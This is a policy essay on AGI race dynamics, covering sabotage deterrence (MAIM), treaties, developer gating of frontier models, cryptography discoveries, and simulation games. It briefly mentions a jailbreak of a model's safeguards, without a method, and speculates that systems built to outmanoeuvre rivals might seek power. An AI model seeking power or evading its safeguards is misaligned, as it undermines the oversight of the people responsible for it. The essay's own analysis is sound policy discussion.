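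### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think advanced AI projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Powerful states could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr disagrees, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

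Part of this disagreement is about what sabotage has to achieve. Ruining one training run might require access to a single site, while destroying a country's ability to build AGI could mean attacking hundreds. A delay could be enough if it let the saboteur catch up, but the saboteur might have to attack again a few months later, against a team that had learned from the first attack. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding, since a few surviving warheads may be enough to deter an attack.

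In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely caused severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, including in wartime. A leading AI project could also use its own systems to find and fix weaknesses. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left.

MAIM's supporters propose an escalation ladder that starts with minor interference to show discomfort, becomes more severe if the rival continues, and leaves missiles for last. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage can deter regardless. That may be true of the risk in general, but the ladder works only if the rival recognizes the early steps as warnings. Engineers who think a training run failed because of a software bug will try to fix it and carry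 on, and the saboteur may then conclude that they have ignored a warning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if decision-makers already believe in it. As in the nuclear standoff, there may always be someone who hasn't understood the threat. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt that governments would have the foresight to take aggressive measures in time, and so does Abecassis. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks as part of their job. The means of sabotage will therefore probably exist, but presidents may still not understand when or why to use them.

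### Why the threat may not last

If an AI project hid and scattered its work, as nuclear powers do with their weapons, rivals would be unable to sabotage it. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) therefore requires each side to leave its most valuable research exposed. Its supporters want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. But companies also have to guard their systems against criminals and terrorists, and that protection makes the systems harder for a foreign government to sabotage.

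Technical progress may have the same effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training models across many sites to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. They think deterrence could slow AI down for a while but not stop it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim otherwise. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until countries can move to a system they can verify.

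A temporary deterrent can give a government a reason to attack while it still can, if it sees that a rival's project will soon be out of reach. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. MAIM would therefore be least stable near its end, unless the agreement that replaces it were ready in time.

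### Mistaken strikes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how MAIM could lead to nuclear war by mistake. In their scenario, one country starts to hide its most advanced work. Another wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most powerful system yet, and fires missiles at it.

Fairly good intelligence might not prevent this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly automated its AI research. If it has, spies will report it 90% of the time, and if it hasn't, they will wrongly report it 10% of the time. Such a report then has only a 32% chance of being true. Nuclear powers get false warnings too, as the Soviet Union did in 1983, but a country with a secure second strike can wait until it is certain. Under MAIM a country can't wait that long, because its rival may have AGI by then.

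Mazarr, Mueller and Rehman warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that countries would want to sabotage each other anyway, and that it is better if they discuss red lines and start with small steps. Root's model supports their argument to some extent, since the two countries in it end up sabotaging each other without following any doctrine.

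But a public threat, like Russell's ultimatum to the Soviet Union, also puts pressure on the government that makes it to follow through. A president who had publicly promised to stop any automated AI research might find it harder to dismiss an uncertain report of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether MAIM or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation, or how MAIM would affect the risk of losing control of AI. MAIM could give researchers more time to make AI safe, but a long standoff might encourage governments to build systems designed to outmanoeuvre an enemy, and these might be more likely to seek power.

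### What leaders believe, and three ways to prevent an attack

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to peace than what it can really do or how close it is. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military uses while its rival feels insecure. But he admits that Washington has much less influence over such talk than companies that use it to attract investors.

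Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups. One of these, denial, means making the attack likely to fail, for example with air defences, decoys, stronger buildings and spare capacity elsewhere. The defender pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Denial also works poorly against cheap attacks. A cyberattack that costs 1 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded is worth trying even with a 2% chance of success.

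Punishment means threatening to make the attacker suffer afterwards. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals probably make this credible against a large missile strike, but not against a computer virus that the victim may never trace to its makers. Sabotaging the attacker's AI project in return is also a weak threat. Mueller notes that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own project to stop the leader's, as a chess player would give up a rook for a queen.

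Reassurance means making it more attractive not to attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they were about to lose the race decisively. The United States could offer joint research, let China see more of what it was doing, or deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable to attack. Like other promises, these promises would be most reliable if the benefits continued only while both sides behaved well.

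Mueller recommends combining the three, but some of the measures conflict. MAIM depends on a country leaving its data centres exposed to reassure its rival, so the country can't also make them as safe as possible through denial. Spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks cause less difficulty, since neither gives a country much more power to attack anyone.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

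The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is uncertainty about how far rivals have got and what they would do. She compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If countries developed AGI quickly and in view of one another, this period would be shorter. AGI might then help governments predict how an opponent would react to a blockade or a troop movement, so that fewer crises escalated.

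Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. In some cases, competition has already led AI companies to cut outside testing of new models from months to days or weeks. The safety policies of the three leading American developers allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other and do great damage before any human understands what is happening. The superpowers needed years of diplomacy to make nuclear deterrence fairly stable, while the balance in AI could change within weeks.

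Both could be right about the danger they describe. Whether a faster path to AGI is safer would then depend on how much speed adds to the yearly risk. Suppose a slow path takes 15 years, with a 2% chance of disaster each year, for a total risk of 26%. A four-year path is safer only if its yearly risk stays below about 7%.

Kreps assumes that rivals can see one another's test results and the scale of their computing. A country in a hurry to win has good reason to hide both, and Kreps concedes that a country could end up at a disadvantage if it is open and its rival isn't. Openness also doesn't require speed, since countries could share the same information while moving slowly. And clear information is reassuring only if it shows that the rivals are roughly level. If it shows that one is months from exclusive access to AGI, the other can use that information to time an attack.

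They also disagreed about how much time was left. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has fitted Brundage's forecast much better. If it is even roughly right, little of Kreps's dangerous period remains to be shortened.

### Restraint and resilience

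Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their infrastructure, AI industries and populations to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this preparation the most important part. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country has a single moment at which it could take over.

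The promise alone wouldn't restrain a country close to exclusive access. For that, Mazarr relies on the country's rivals being nearly as advanced and able to retaliate in many ways. That would work if leads stayed small, but not if one country gained several years' advantage in a few months. The promise to keep up could also cause trouble before then, because a country investing heavily to avoid falling behind looks much like one trying to win.

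Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for a dangerous transition, whatever course it takes, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these change. The aim is to avoid disaster during the transition rather than to win the race or slow it down.

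This strategy doesn't depend on an agreement that someone could break. It would succeed even if a rival got exclusive access to AGI, as long as the United States could still defend itself and retaliate. That is a realistic aim for the largest powers if Fearon is right that a well-prepared nuclear arsenal would survive. The strategy offers much less to countries without nuclear weapons, or to any country whose countermeasures take years to build while the leader's weapons improve every month.

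### A cartel of AI powers

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think a treaty to limit AI itself would fail. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell them apart would learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Members might have to put a digital watermark in their military AI, run it on special chips or keep it on separate networks.

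Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s anyone could tell them apart, because the superpowers had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while the space agencies kept their rockets above ground so that they could carry more.

The cartel would supply military AI only to countries that followed its rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear technology. A company that cheated could lose access to government customers and important markets. That could seriously hurt a company, but it would do little to deter a state that expected to dominate the world. Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that a cartel is possible only if cheating brings small, brief advantages and the first country to get AGI can't use it to eliminate its adversaries. Their plan therefore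 works only if the strong claim about exclusive access is false.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a treaty, because they think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of an isolated government project, but it is less true of the companies now closest to AGI, which sell their models to the public. Inspectors would have to work out which part of an ordinary business was dangerous.

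### Agreeing to stop, or building AGI together

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the case for mutual restraint with simple payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But 2 is a very low value for a decisive military advantage. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be at least even.

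An agreement also needs a penalty that still works when a country is close to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. They find few concrete enforcement proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. Sanctions can hurt a country that depends on foreign chips and customers, but they may come too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a step towards cooperation because they doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. On this view, a treaty would replace spies with inspectors but keep the threat to disable a project that broke the rules. The treaty would make mistakes less likely, but if a country expelled the inspectors, the others would have to decide whether to sabotage its projects, as they would under MAIM.

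Countries could instead build AGI together and share control of it. They could spread the computers among several members, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have done with nuclear plants, and require more than one government to approve each major step. One member might still copy the software just before it was finished. It would then have the whole system, not just the part on its own territory, as it would after seizing a nuclear plant.

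The partners could protect themselves by giving every member a complete copy of the AGI from the start, along with enough computing power to use it. A member that broke the agreement would then not have exclusive access to AGI, and the others could respond with equally capable systems, as long as they noticed before the violator's version had improved far beyond theirs. However, spies and criminals would have more copies to steal, and more governments could cause an accident.

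## What developers do with exclusive models now, and how people play simulated races

AI companies often have a model that outsiders can't use, sometimes for months, and they have to decide who gets access. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to share an AGI that could set off an intelligence explosion.

### Who gets the strongest models

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 for useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos comes without those safeguards.

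Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28 to a small group of "cyber defenders", people who protect computer systems from attack. It planned to add others through a programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. According to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), applicants go through a background check, only their internal security teams may use the model, and they may not pass on their access.

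OpenAI restricted some of what its Astra model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated at this level of danger.

| Developer | What only approved users could get | What everyone could get, and when |
|---|---|---|
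| Anthropic | A preview of Mythos, from April 2026 | Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, on June 9 |
| OpenAI | Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities, at first | The rest of Astra |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, from October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon, on November 10 |

The government also decides who has access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended under American export controls after someone found a way around Fable's safeguards. Both models returned three weeks after their release. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes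 and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows.

### Misuse, profit or advantage

All three companies connect their restrictions to the danger of misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that people could use the model's cybersecurity abilities to do serious damage if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's restrictions fit this explanation. The company limits two dangerous subjects, sells nearly everything else, and charges the same for both versions. A company that wanted to profit from scarcity would presumably charge more for the version that few can have.

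It is hard to tell whether developers are acting out of caution or for profit, because both motives favour selling widely while blocking the worst uses. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies that want to convince investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. A serious attack carried out with one of their models would hurt them with both groups.

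A developer that withheld models to stay ahead would mainly withhold the ability to do AI research, and would care less about hacking or biology. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell models that write software, and competitors can learn a good deal from using them. So far, then, the companies aren't withholding the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

Developers get to use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic reports that before the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Every developer has a period like this between building a model and releasing it, and outsiders can't easily tell how long it lasts or how much research the company gets done in it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay of this kind allows a firm to race unobserved.

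### The cryptography findings

A developer can have exclusive knowledge of a discovery even when others have access to the model that made it. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digitally signing documents, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

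While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government and kept the details secret. VandeHei reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

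The public learned of this on December 2, when three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

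The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration requested a pause, and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause, so it isn't certain what the agency asked for.

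In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings, had tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics and doesn't have these weaknesses, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

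Anthropic and OpenAI told people to change their encryption, which will make knowledge of its secret weakness worthless once everyone has done so. A company that wanted to exploit the weakness would have said nothing and read other people's messages. The warning counts against the idea that a company will always keep an advantage for itself. But both companies depended on the same encryption and had customers to protect, so the warning also served their own interests.

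The companies also shared selectively, as Britain did with the Enigma secret. They gave the American government a report and everyone else, including allies and rivals, a warning without details. Until other countries replace their encryption, American officials know more about its weaknesses than those countries do, which a Chinese official would have little reason to find reassuring.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that such a secret can last. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies. She therefore wants weaknesses disclosed carefully, so that people have time to fix them, but opposes slowing the research that finds them, because adversaries could still make the same discoveries if Americans stopped looking. Goldwasser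 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports her argument. But both are American and have similar models and enormous computing power, so this doesn't establish that a Chinese laboratory is equally close. The argument is also stronger for mathematics than for AGI. Anyone with the right idea can find a flaw in a cipher, but a country that worked out how to build AGI would still need the computers to run it.

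### How long exclusivity lasts

Anthropic went from limiting its Mythos preview to selected organizations to selling a public model of the same class in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Google took 13 days to open Gemini 4 Carbon to everyone. Both companies chose when to open access, so these periods don't show how long they could have stayed ahead, which depends on their competitors.

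The competitors are very close. When Google introduced Carbon, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 59 points on an index of overall ability, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). On November 9 Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis then ranked first. Carbon had lost its lead before Google announced its general release the next day (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

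A difference of one or two points on the index can't be converted into months of research. The index also leaves out most of the models that companies are still testing privately, so it would not show that a company had pulled far ahead until that company released something. Still, a company with a large private lead would lose customers to competitors while it waited, and the frequent changes at the top of the ranking suggest that no company has been waiting long.

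Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models had trailed the best ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the American leaders. Three months is shorter than the six-month lead in Bostrom and Kokotajlo's examples, and it is an upper limit on how long the leaders could keep an ability to themselves, because competitors with closed models usually catch up sooner.

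Each ability then spreads further as its cost falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that was much faster than the average rate.

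These figures measure the cost of running a model, which a follower still has to build or obtain. Lower costs also help the leader, which can run 13 times as many copies of last year's model for the same money. Cheaper AI makes it hard to keep a fixed level of ability exclusive, but it doesn't stop a leader from staying ahead. The claim about exclusive access to AGI depends on whether the leader's lead starts to grow.

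### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

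If those tasks were typical of all research, and the agents' work took up none of the researchers' time, researchers would have 54% of their work left to do. They could work up to 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.3 times in March. To work ten times as fast, they would have to hand over 90% of their work successfully.

The true speed-up could be lower, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and have to check the results, and longer projects also need someone to decide what is worth doing. The speed-up could be higher if agents run many experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The tasks still left to people hold back the whole process, so an agent that trains models well is of limited use if people still have to write most of the code around it.

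A 1.85-fold speed-up would extend a six-month lead to about 11 months if nobody else had it, but Anthropic and Google sell agents of similar quality.

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, expects much faster change soon. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

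That is a forecast from a small group, and it rests heavily on one estimate. But it isn't obviously out of line with OpenAI's own measurements, in which its agents doubled their success rate in seven months. If one company got such a researcher several months before the others and kept it private, leads might not stay as small and short-lived as they are now.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

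In its 2018 *Charter*, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

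It is unclear whether this promise still holds. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five principles guide its work, beginning with democratization. Adopting new principles does not necessarily withdraw the old promise, but OpenAI's plans are those of a competitor. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published that September, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's main goals.

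If the AI Futures Project is right, some company may already have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would have to help another project only if that project were ahead and OpenAI judged that it was safe and shared OpenAI's values. While three companies are within two points of each other, each can reasonably believe that it will build AGI first. OpenAI's promise to help would be easier to apply if one project had a clear lead, but a project with a large enough lead might not want help.

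OpenAI now presents competition itself as a protection. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and propose shared safety standards. These aims can conflict, because if competition keeps power dispersed, a company that stops competing to help the leader makes a concentration of power more likely.

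### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to slow down together could also break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, because customers then pay more or get less. After the heads of several AI companies publicly supported a slowdown in September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

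Public statements are very different from a signed contract, and the suit may fail. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against even discussing a joint pause. Fudenberg and Koh's remedies for a race depend on firms learning more about one another's unreleased models, and a court could also find that kind of exchange suspicious.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies compare safety tests, but it might not protect an agreement to stop training larger models.

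Antitrust law is less of an obstacle if the government sets the pace itself, since companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. It also doesn't prevent the American and Chinese governments from reaching an agreement. It mainly blocks the easiest form of cooperation, in which a few executives agree among themselves before any government is ready to act.

### How people play simulated races

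Simulation games can put players in a position that no company has yet reached. The longest-running is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies as the technology becomes more powerful. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) describes an early version, which Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had tested at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience running 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilize the simulated world, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was also critical, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

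The players' trouble with agreements fits the commitment problem, but the same people designed, ran and interpreted the games. The designers' rules determine how fast AI improves and what it can do, so the games aren't independent evidence that a lead would grow. The players also knew the exercise was about the dangers of AI, which might have made them more cautious than real officials, or more willing to gamble because their choices had no real consequences.

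RAND's exercises are about managing a crisis. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, players act as senior American officials during a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks and consider how to respond before they know who or what is responsible. The scenario is relevant to threats of sabotage, which are also harder to manage when nobody can trace an attack. It provides little evidence about whether a country with exclusive access to AGI would share it.

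The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional account of a race between an American company and China. Participants played governments, companies and AI systems, which helped the team find moves it hadn't thought of. The exercises weren't designed to measure how often players share or attack, and because they shaped the scenario, they can't be used to confirm it.

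### Why present conduct is weak evidence

No AI system now gives its owner anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic can find flaws in widely used encryption, but it can't ignore the American government, and it would lose customers to OpenAI and Google if it stopped selling its models. Its willingness to sell them may therefore come from principle or from necessity, and American nuclear restraint between 1945 and 1949 may also have come from either.

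A better test would come if one company built an AI researcher much better than anyone else's. The company would have to choose between selling it for income and keeping it to stay ahead. Until now, companies have mostly withheld abilities that could help criminals. Withholding one that could help competitors would be a sign that the company had begun to value its lead more than the income.
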